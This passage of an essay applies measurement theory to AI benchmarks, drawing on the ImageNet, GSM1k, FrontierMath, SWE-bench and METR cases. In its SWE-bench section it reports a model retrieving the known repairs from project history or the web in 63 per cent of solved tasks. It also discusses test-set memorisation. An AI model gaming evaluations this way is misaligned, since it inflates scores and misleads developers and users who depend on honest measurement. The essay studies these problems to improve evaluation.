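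Correcting only one error can make the result less accurate. If the company only repaired the faulty items, the score would rise to about 85 per cent, even further from the true value. A score can also be close to the true value because several large errors happen to cancel.

Sampling from the wrong population can distort a result more than it does here. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a team that wants to know how often a search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use. If the team samples conversations in which testers deliberately tried to provoke bad answers, it will probably greatly overestimate the rate, however many conversations it reads.

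### Tests as samples of a domain

Psychologists worked out much of this for human tests decades ago. In *domain sampling*, the items on a test are a random sample from a large domain, such as all the words a ten-year-old might need to spell. A child's true score is the share of the whole domain that the child can spell. If the correlation between any two single items is r, the expected correlation between two separate tests of k items each is

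kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.1, the correlation is 0.69 with 20 items and 0.96 with 200, so longer tests rank children more consistently.

*Generalizability theory*, which the American psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, allows for several sources of variation at once. An essay mark, for example, depends on the pupil, the topic and the examiner. Setting more topics does not reduce the effect of a single examiner's preference for a certain style.

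Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. For a ranking of models based on n tasks and k harnesses, reliability is

M / (M + T/n + H/k + R/(nk))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, H is the variance from some models doing better with particular harnesses, and R is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 would mean the ranking contains no noise.

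With the invented values M = 1, T = 1, H = 0.5 and R = 3.3, a design with 50 tasks and two harnesses has a reliability of 0.77. An infinite number of tasks would raise it only to 0.80, because the term H/k remains. A design with 25 tasks and four harnesses takes the same number of runs as the first and has a reliability of 0.83.

Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in real data. Even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped much more, raising the projected reliability of a ranking across diverse tasks from 0.44 to 0.75. Each of these benchmarks is evidently a narrow sample of what agents do.

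Reliability concerns the order of the models, so it does not detect an error that raises all the scores equally, such as one that adds 12 points to every system on a leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues also caution that generalizing to new tasks like those in a benchmark does not show that the benchmark represents real-world use. Showing that requires someone to specify what the tasks should represent.

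### Three ways to specify the tasks

A *sampling frame* is a list of real work from which evaluators draw tasks at random, such as the company's record of faults. For a system already in use, *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) suggests randomly sampling its outputs over a certain period.

This doesn't work for a system that nobody has used yet. Evaluators could give it the messages people sent to an older system, but what users type depends on the previous answer, so a conversation may stop making sense after the first reply. They could simulate users instead, but they would need evidence that the simulated users behave like real ones. A sampling frame also includes only work that somebody recorded. If customers have given up reporting a certain kind of fault, the company's list doesn't contain it.

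Evaluators can also define D by a program that generates tasks. For instance, the program could choose two ten-digit numbers uniformly at random and ask for their product. There are 8.1 × 10¹⁹ possible questions, so anyone can produce a fresh test set, and memorizing old questions hardly helps a system. A computer supplies the right answers. Once evaluators have fixed the wording and the conditions, this definition leaves almost nothing open, but few people need to know how well an AI system multiplies ten-digit numbers. A program that inserts faults into working software would be more useful, though its faults may not resemble the ones programmers make.

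Examination boards generally use a *blueprint*, in which experts specify topics, formats and levels of difficulty and give each a share of the test. A blueprint for an assistant that answers tax questions might assign 40 per cent to income tax, 30 per cent to payroll, 20 per cent to sales tax and 10 per cent to penalties, and require a calculation in half of the questions. Experts can include important tasks that are too rare to show up in a sample of real work. But two teams of question writers may interpret the same blueprint differently.

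Difficulty is especially hard to specify in this way. NIST estimated how difficult each GPQA-Diamond question was for the 22 models, and the estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the writers' labels may be wrong even for people. In either case, a blueprint that specifies "40 hard questions" doesn't determine how hard the test will be for an AI system.

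### What a definition leaves open

If the company had written only that "about a fifth" of the faults should be large, shares of 15 and 25 per cent would both comply, giving θ values of 72.5 and 67.5 per cent. This 5-point range is definitional uncertainty, and testing more faults would not reduce it.

The choice of weights can matter far more. Suppose a small fault takes a programmer one hour to fix and a large one takes 16. If every fault counts equally, θ is 70 per cent. If every hour of work counts equally, the large faults have 80 per cent of the weight and

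θ = 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 per cent

Both figures are correct for the same system and the same list of faults. A manager needs the first to estimate how many customers will get a quick fix, and something closer to the second to estimate how much work the system will save. Stating the weights makes clear which figure is meant.

A word like "reasoning" is harder to define. Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels, adapted from a political science framework. The *background concept* is the broad set of meanings people attach to a word. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that specifies what evaluators should observe. *Measurement instruments* put that definition into practice, for example with scoring rules and instructions for graders, and applying them produces the *measurements*. The systematized concept corresponds roughly to a metrologist's definition,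 and the instruments to its realization.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. In their example, mathematical reasoning, the MATH benchmark started from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath started from an interest in AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Benchmarks with such different starting points may disagree, and without an explicit definition of mathematical reasoning nobody can tell whether a disagreement is an error. Keller, Steed and Bergman observe in a post on NIST's research blog, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, that claims about mathematical reasoning often don't match what a benchmark measures, which may be accuracy at answering maths problems.

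Wallach and colleagues expect that separating the levels will let policymakers, users and others who cannot read evaluation code help decide what to measure. They also expect it to keep arguments about the concept separate from arguments about the test. They mention the IBM System/360 as a precedent, since its designers separated the computer's logical structure from its physical construction.

Their four levels leave out the population of tasks, which they discuss mainly in an appendix. Chouldechova and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the later paper, give the population the same status as the concept. That fits AI capabilities better, since the company's figure fell from 70 to 40 per cent when only the weights changed.

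Several years earlier, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo had proposed treating benchmarks as measuring instruments in *Metrology for AI* (2019). They compared WordSim-353, a set of word pairs with human ratings of how similar the words are, to the original metre rod. They also adopted the metrologists' view that nobody can know a true value exactly, and that more than one true value can fit an incomplete definition.

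BenchCouncil, an organization that works on benchmarks and standards, is more optimistic about true values. Its theory of evaluation, *Evaluatology* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), takes as an axiom that a well-defined evaluation condition, applied to a well-defined subject, has a true outcome. It defines a benchmark as a simplified, sampled version of such a condition. Another axiom states that results from different samples converge on the true value for the population.

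The two positions are compatible if "well-defined" means that everything affecting the result has been fixed, including the weights. But the axiom about convergence applies only to random samples. In the company's example, larger samples of public faults converge on 82 per cent.

### Is a convention good enough?

An obvious objection is that nothing in nature determines D. The Planck constant is the same in Canada and Germany, whereas two companies with different customers have different faults. Whoever chooses the tasks also influences which system scores higher. Suppose system A scores 80 per cent on programming tasks and 50 per cent on legal ones, while system B scores 60 and 70. A scores higher overall if programming has more than half of the weight, and B does if it has less. A critic could argue that if the choice of D is a convention, writing down D only replaces an arbitrary test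 set with an arbitrary description.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, accepts part of the premise. He argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that people choose. He also warns that a single scale of capability may not exist. Suppose three systems rank A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two and C beats A on two, so defining "more capable" as "better on most tasks" gives no consistent ranking. An average over D always produces an order, but that order depends on the weights.

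The candela shows that an official unit can rest partly on a convention. The SI fixes the luminous efficacy of green light at one frequency at 683 lumens per watt. For other colours, lighting engineers use an agreed curve V, which describes how sensitive a standard observer's eye is at each wavelength. The light output of a lamp, in lumens, is then

683 × Σ V(λ) × P(λ)

where P(λ) is the power in watts that the lamp emits around wavelength λ. One watt of green light counts as 683 lumens, and one watt of deep red light at 650 nanometres as about 73. This has the same form as the definition of θ, with wavelengths in place of tasks and the sensitivity of the eye in place of the weights.

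International experts agreed on the curve in 1924. Lighting engineers still use it, although individual eyes differ and later experiments showed that it understates the eye's sensitivity to blue light. Because the curve doesn't depend on any particular lamp or detector, a laboratory can build a better detector and measure the same quantity more accurately. That would be impossible if the instrument defined the quantity. So the critic is wrong to infer from the conventional choice of D that a definition can't be separate from its test sets.

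The comparison only partly answers the objection, though. All visible light can be ordered by wavelength, so the experts could be sure that the curve left nothing out. Nobody has a comparable list of all programming tasks, let alone all reasoning tasks. Laboratories can also measure the power at each wavelength in watts without using the curve, while evaluators usually learn how a system does on a task only by running some version of the task and scoring it. A single curve is enough for most lighting, but a hospital and a software company need different task distributions.

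Light also does not change in response to the curve. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same competitive pressures shape both AI measurements and what they measure, so the measurements are not external. Once a task distribution becomes important, developers will train for it. If they improve on the whole distribution, the capability as defined has improved, but the definition may become a poorer guide to performance on other tasks, as the octane number did when engines changed.

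The candela example almost fully answers the objection for a test-item generator like the one for multiplication. With a sampling frame, it works for a particular employer and period. It gives the least support to a general claim about "reasoning", because people would first have to agree on the convention.

A conventional definition can fail if separate teams cannot realize it consistently. Suppose two teams that share no items, writers or graders each build a 198-question test from the same description of D, and a model scores about 78 per cent. The standard error of the difference between the two tests is √(2.9² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.1 points. A 5-point gap could easily arise by chance, but a 15-point gap would mean that at least one team had made a mistake or that the description was loose enough to allow both tests. Agreement is informative only if the teams don't share their errors, as with the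 two methods of realizing the kilogram.

### Capability as a trait

Some researchers object that an average over tasks is the wrong kind of quantity. In their view, a capability is a trait that explains why a system succeeds on some tasks and fails on others. The usual model comes from psychological testing. In a simple version, a system of ability a answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

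1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A system with a = 1 would score about 73 per cent on questions of difficulty 0 and 27 per cent on questions of difficulty 2. Its average score changes with D while its ability stays the same. If the model is right, evaluators can also predict scores on a new set of tasks from the tasks' difficulty, which they can't do from an average alone.

Averages hide how much scores vary. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes two artificial systems, one that scores 0.75 every time and another that scores 0.6 half the time and 0.9 the other half. Both average 0.75, but somebody who needs at least 0.7 every time can use only the first.

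NIST found a real example in BIG-Bench Hard. A set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about simple tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the table questions than on the logic questions, but their performance varied more between questions. It would therefore be easier to predict which table questions they would get wrong next time.

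One number may not be enough to describe a model's ability, which is a problem for the trait view. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) tested several models on adapted parts of a standard human intelligence test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 145 on verbal comprehension, better than 99.9 per cent of people, but only 81 on perceptual reasoning, the 10th percentile. The other models were below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning. Newer models may well do better, so the unevenness matters more than the scores themselves. In people, these abilities tend to go together, which makes a single intelligence score somewhat useful, but such a score would have predicted very little for these models.

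Evaluators could instead use several traits and test each one by predicting scores on tasks that were not used to estimate it. If a trait passed such tests repeatedly, evaluators would have a theory that connects the quantity to different procedures, which Rockwell hardness lacks. Test sets with different content could then measure the same quantity, as air and platinum thermometers do. Without such a theory, it is safer to report the average over a stated D, which is also what the software company needs to know before it buys the system.

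Defining a capability as a trait would still require some conventions. Perrier notes that the zero point of such an ability scale is arbitrary. The choice of questions also affects what the trait is. If nine out of ten questions in a science test are about chemistry, a model's estimated "scientific ability" will mostly be its ability in chemistry.

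## What happened when AI test sets were rebuilt or corrected

A test set rebuilt from the same description is a second realization of the same measurand, like a kilogram realized by another laboratory. If nobody has tuned a system to either set, its two scores should agree within sampling error. Evaluators have an advantage over metrologists because they can run dozens of systems on both sets and compare how the scores change. If the new set is harder, every system should score lower on it, whereas if some systems memorized the old items, only those systems should. Scores sometimes also differ because one set measures something nobody intended.

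### ImageNet, built twice

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had competed to classify the same test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that they had gradually fitted their systems to those images. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

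Recht and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for images from about the same years as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then looked at grids of 48 images and selected the ones that showed a given object, such as a throne. The share of workers who select an image is its *selection frequency*. For each class of object, the researchers picked ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

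Every system did worse on the new images. The scores below are the percentage of images for which the system's first guess was right.

| System | Old test set | New test set | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

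Sampling error was about 1 point either way, too small to explain the drops. Tuning doesn't explain them well either. The later systems came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost more if tuning were the cause, but they lost slightly less. The new score was roughly 1.11 times the old one, minus 20.2 points. The order of the systems also hardly changed. PNASNet went from first place to third, and AlexNet stayed in 64th. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, though they could not rule out a form of tuning that inflates every system's old score by the same amount.

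They did the same with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and there which system declined more depends on whether one compares accuracy or error rates. The best system's accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, while that of an older method called random features fell by 12.5 points, from 85.6 to 73.1 per cent. But the best system's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent, while the older method's did not quite double.

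A simple model suggests a fairer scale for such comparisons. Suppose each system has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the version that Recht and colleagues use as an illustration, the score is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If only the mean difficulty rises, every system moves down by the same distance along the horizontal axis of that curve. For ImageNet, the distance works out at 0.36 for PNASNet, 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.32 for Fisher vectors. These are close enough to count as a uniform shift, even though the systems differ enormously in quality.

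Recht and colleagues also built two easier versions from the same pool of Flickr images.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs that most workers recognized. "Flickr photographs that most people agree show a throne" describes each set equally well, yet their average scores differ by up to 13.9 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and best neural networks they tested after AlexNet. This difference is definitional uncertainty, which adding more images would not have reduced.

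### An error in the matching

The matched set should still have been as hard as the original, at least as far as selection frequency measures difficulty. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced the difference in difficulty to random error in Recht and colleagues' frequency estimates. Each estimate came from about ten workers, and the errors did not cancel out.

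As a hypothetical example, suppose workers select a clear image 90 per cent of the time and an unclear one 60 per cent of the time. Clear images make up 80 per cent of the old ImageNet set, because its makers had already filtered it, but only 20 per cent of fresh search results. If eight out of ten workers selected an image, the chance that it is clear is about 86 per cent if it comes from the old set, but only about 29 per cent if it comes from the fresh results, which contain many more unclear images that could get eight votes by luck. Replacing old images that got eight votes with fresh ones that got eight votes therefore replaces mostly clear images with mostly unclear ones.

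Engstrom and colleagues work out a simple case in which the matched set is a mixture. With n workers per image, a share

n / (n + α + β)

of the images follows the intended distribution, and the rest are like unfiltered search results. The constants α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the search results. If both are 2, ten workers give a share of 10/14, or 71 per cent. The bias shrinks with more workers but never quite disappears.

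Rechecking the original votes could not have revealed this error, because Recht and colleagues had used those votes to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that land heads every time. Only new flips would show that the coins are fair. Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old set and 80.7 per cent for the new one, whereas in the first votes the new set's average had been 2 points higher.

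Correcting for the bias reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6, with an uncertainty of 1.5. The 3.6 figure depends on a statistical model of the true frequencies. Two cruder corrections left drops of 5.7 and 4.6 points, so the exact size of the remaining drop is debatable, but under all three methods the matching accounts for at least half of the original drop. The correction also lowered the slope from 1.11 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, which removed the evidence that better systems lose less. The remaining 3.6 points could come from tuning, differences between the groups of workers, or some other difference between the sets.

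As with PTB's oxygen error, a careful team followed a documented procedure and estimated its random error correctly, but missed a bias several times larger. This bias, however, was in the second realization, and at first it looked like a weakness of the systems being tested.

### GSM1k: who had seen the questions?

GSM8k is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By 2024 the best language models scored above 95 per cent on it, but because the problems were widely available online, nobody knew how much of that performance came from memorization. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from writers who were not allowed to use chatbots.

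Zhang and colleagues specified the target more explicitly than the makers of ImageNet had. Every problem had to be solvable using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the writers matched GSM8k's distribution of the number of steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This alone reduced 2,108 problems to 1,419. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8k's, and large numbers are harder for models, so the team also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k.

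Human annotators also compared the new problems with the old ones. Given four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, against the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In a timed test, annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, which suggests that the new set is no harder. But with only 14 annotators, the timed test could easily miss a difference in difficulty of several per cent.

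The table groups some of the 63 models by family. A positive gap means a higher score on the old problems.

| Family | Models tested | Gap between old and new problems, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 and 8.0 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 3.4 to 6.4 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Mistral's own models | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 |
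| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 |

The comparison between models is better evidence than the timed test with people. Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.2 and 76.0 per cent on the old problems, but 69.0 and 75.0 per cent on the new ones. If the new set were harder, both should have lost about the same amount. Their drops differ by 5.3 points, only about twice the standard error of that difference, so this pair proves little by itself. But nearly all the Phi and Mistral models also did worse on the new problems, and chance is unlikely to produce such consistent drops within model families.

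To look for memorization, Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the old test problems. Models more likely to generate the text tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would mean a much stronger link.) Math-Shepherd, a model trained on worked solutions, had one of the largest gaps, 7.2 points, although it was not especially likely to generate the problems. The Llemma models' training data included a few of the test problems, yet these models showed hardly any gap. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions, for instance by collecting similar problems for training or keeping whichever version of the model scores best.

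Even the models with large gaps could do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6.3 points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them. The largest Mistral model had no gap, unlike the rest of its family. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test questions away from that model alone, so they lean towards the explanation that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about any system now in use.

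### FrontierMath and the wrong answers

Unlike a rebuilding, a correction keeps most of the questions the same. The research institute Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right and promised a human review. It published a corrected version on 12 June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) states that the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

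The list of changes accounts for that figure. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the easier part, and removed 5. In Tier 4, the research-level part, it corrected 12 and removed 7. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, and 338 remain after the 12 removals. The share of problems corrected or removed was similar in both parts, at 43 and 38 per cent, so the errors were not confined to problems the reviewers could barely follow.

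After an audit of FrontierMath fixed errors in 42 per cent of its problems, scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly the same, according to two digests of Epoch AI's announcements, Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). One would expect this if the answer key was wrong. Suppose a system solves a share q of the problems correctly, and its correct answers never match the key on the faulty 42 per cent. Its old score is then 0.58q. A weak system with q = 20 per cent would have scored 11.6, about 8 points too low, and a strong one with q = 90 per cent would have scored 52.2, about 38 points too low. The errors leave the order unchanged but shrink the strong system's apparent lead from 70 points to about 41.

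Digital Applied reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 88 per cent on the corrected Tier 4. If all 19 faulty problems in the old version had been unanswerable, no honest solver could have scored above 62 per cent on it. The real ceiling was presumably higher, because some errors would have left a problem answerable. Still, the example suggests that wrong answers can remain in a hard test for a long time because they hardly affect the scores while every system fails nearly every problem.

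Epoch AI reviewed its own benchmark, in a project that OpenAI supports. Outsiders can hardly repeat the review, because most of the problems are secret. Secrecy protects a test set from contamination, but it also prevents outside readers from spotting wrong answers.

### Two audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can repair real faults in open-source software. The system receives the program and a description of the fault, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 tasks, because some of the original tasks were impossible to solve as written.

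In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found that the tests for at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) reject working repairs. Every leading model it tried could also reproduce some of the original programmers' repairs, which suggests contamination. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE bench Verified benchmark is contaminated*, the tests required details that the task never mentions, such as a function name, in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, and checked for unrelated features in 18.8 per cent. Whale Alert's summary names the wrong model for the audit, so its details deserve some caution.

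The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a good model tended to fail. Unfair tests are more common among such tasks than in the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, which is a lower limit on the faulty share. The audit could not have found tests so lenient that they accept a bad repair, because those tasks would mostly be among the ones o3 solved.

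OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, which draws on a wider range of projects. Whale Alert reports that models that scored about 70 per cent on Verified scored about 23 per cent on Pro. Both sets are supposed to measure the repair of real faults, but nobody matched their difficulty the way Zhang and colleagues had for arithmetic. The two scores alone therefore can't show whether the drop of about 47 points came from contamination, harder tasks or both.

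SWE-Bench Pro did not stay useful for long either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and reports that the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces the problems to the way the makers took tasks from real projects. Programmers write tests to check their own repair, and such tests can be too strict or too vague for judging somebody else's. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, a contributor who had independently gone through the whole set judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, though "broken" may cover more than "unsolvable". Both estimates are still large, and the independent check matters because OpenAI competes with the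 other companies whose models the benchmark ranks.

Some systems also looked up the answers. Hyrax (2026), a software company, reports a June study by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, had looked up the repair in the project's history or on the web in 63 per cent of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked both sources, Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. The score of Cursor's own model fell by a similar amount.

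Hyrax suggests that over half of the apparent successes may reflect retrieval instead of problem-solving. The second experiment doesn't fully support this. Sixty-three per cent of 87.1 is about 55 points, but blocking access lowered the score by only 14, so the system could evidently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without retrieval, even though it used retrieval when it could. The score with access blocked is also close to the 70 per cent that a system could reach without copying if 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. A system with access to the project's history can pass even an unfair test, because it can copy the function name that the task doesn't mention.

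### METR's time horizon on a new set of tasks

METR, a non-profit organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reports a *50% time horizon*. It first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then fits a curve for the probability that a system succeeds on a task of human length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The constant b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. METR (2026) tries to correct the misreading that h is how long a system can work unattended.

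In January 2026, METR changed its set of tasks but kept the same formula. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had been confusing or easy to pass by a trick. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

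| System | Horizon on the first suite, in minutes | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1, in minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Horizon estimates fell for old systems and rose for recent ones, so measured progress became faster. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the first suite and 131 days on the second. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better suite. It adds that the revision showed how important it is to define the distribution of tasks.

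The new values generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's announcement, which gave the model a first estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also points out that the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share 155. Results that depend on so many common tasks should agree much more closely than the intervals require.

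METR also changed its harness at the same time, and tested the effect by running five systems on the first suite with both the old and new harnesses. With the new harness, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of this is noise, but GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with the old harness. For Claude Opus 4.5, the new harness seems to have lowered the horizon by about 19 minutes, while the new tasks seem to have raised it by 50.

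METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) later reported a mistake in the curve's *regularization*, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of earlier models by less. A 20 per cent cut would lower Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256, so a detail of the fitting could change the result more than adding 73 new tasks.

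The formula shows why horizon estimates for recent models are so sensitive to the slope, b. Suppose a system succeeds on 80 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and the suite has few longer ones. Then (8/h)^b must equal 0.25. If b = 1, the horizon is 32 hours. If a penalty flattens the curve slightly, to b = 0.9, the horizon becomes 37 hours. With b = 0.6 it is 81 hours. A handful of long tasks may not be enough to tell these curves apart. For an older system that succeeds on half of the five-minute tasks, the horizon is five minutes whatever the slope.

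This is presumably also why METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Beyond that point, the result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The first suite had the same weakness at shorter task lengths. The critique *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of that suite's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. A success rate near 50 per cent on 14 tasks has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

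### What a definition would have helped to diagnose

| Case | What happened to the scores | Would a separate definition have helped to find the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet rebuilt | All fell by a similar amount | Partly |
| FrontierMath corrected | All rose, with much the same ranking | No |
| GSM1k | Some model families fell and others did not | Only in building the second set |
| SWE-bench, unfair tests | Correct repairs failed | Yes, if it says what counts as a repair |
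| SWE-bench Pro, access blocked | Both systems in the report fell | Yes, if it covers the conditions |
| METR's new suite | Old systems fell and recent ones rose | Yes |

The makers of ImageNet could have defined a target distribution of true selection frequencies, that is, how often people should be able to recognize its images. Two of the three test sets that Recht and colleagues built would plainly have missed that target. The third would have missed it too, but that would not have been clear from the definition alone. Engstrom and colleagues needed new votes and statistical analysis to find the bias.

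Someone had to check the mathematics to find FrontierMath's wrong answers. A description of the intended population of problems would not have exposed any of them. Mathematics defines the correct answer to each problem independently of the answer key, which is why everyone could accept the changes as corrections.

Zhang and colleagues needed a description of GSM8k to write comparable problems for GSM1k, but it did not have to be perfect. If the new set is harder by δ, the gap between each model's old and new scores grows by about δ, which cancels when one model's gap is subtracted from another's. This works best for models with similar scores, and it assumes that the new writers' style doesn't suit some models better. The comparison can show that certain models did unusually well on the old questions, but not whether they had memorized them, which a definition can't settle either.

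The faults in SWE-bench are different because, without a definition, it isn't clear that they are faults. A test that demands an unmentioned function name is valid if the benchmark measures how well a system reproduces the original programmers' work, but wrong if the measurand is the share of repairs that make the program behave as the fault report specifies. Whether a system may look up the repair in the project's history also depends on the definition. A programmer facing a new fault can read the history too, but the repair isn't in it yet, so a definition that described those working conditions would have ruled out the shortcut.

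METR's change of task suite, which raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, is the hardest to interpret because the horizon's definition specifies a 50 per cent success rate but not the population of tasks. If METR had stated a population, it could have asked which suite represented that population better and treated the difference as an error in one of them. Since it did not, both values can be correct, just as the same steel can have two correct hardness values if the test changes.

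## Protocols, laboratory comparisons and linked test versions in AI evaluation

Metrologists support the definition of the kilogram with written procedures, comparisons between laboratories, and rules for replacing one standard with the next. AI evaluators have developed versions of all three, but for different benchmarks, and they rarely use them together.

### Written protocols

NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. According to NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the guide is voluntary.

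The draft's ideas have already spread through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the draft and adopts three of its principles for designing a protocol: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled.

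A protocol covers everything evaluators do during a test, including how they choose items, word prompts, query the model and score the answers. Under NAAIMES, evaluators should score all models by the same criteria but have more flexibility in how the models produce their answers, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Two evaluators can therefore both follow the guidance yet test the same model under different conditions, much as two laboratories could follow ISO's hardness method but use different hold times.

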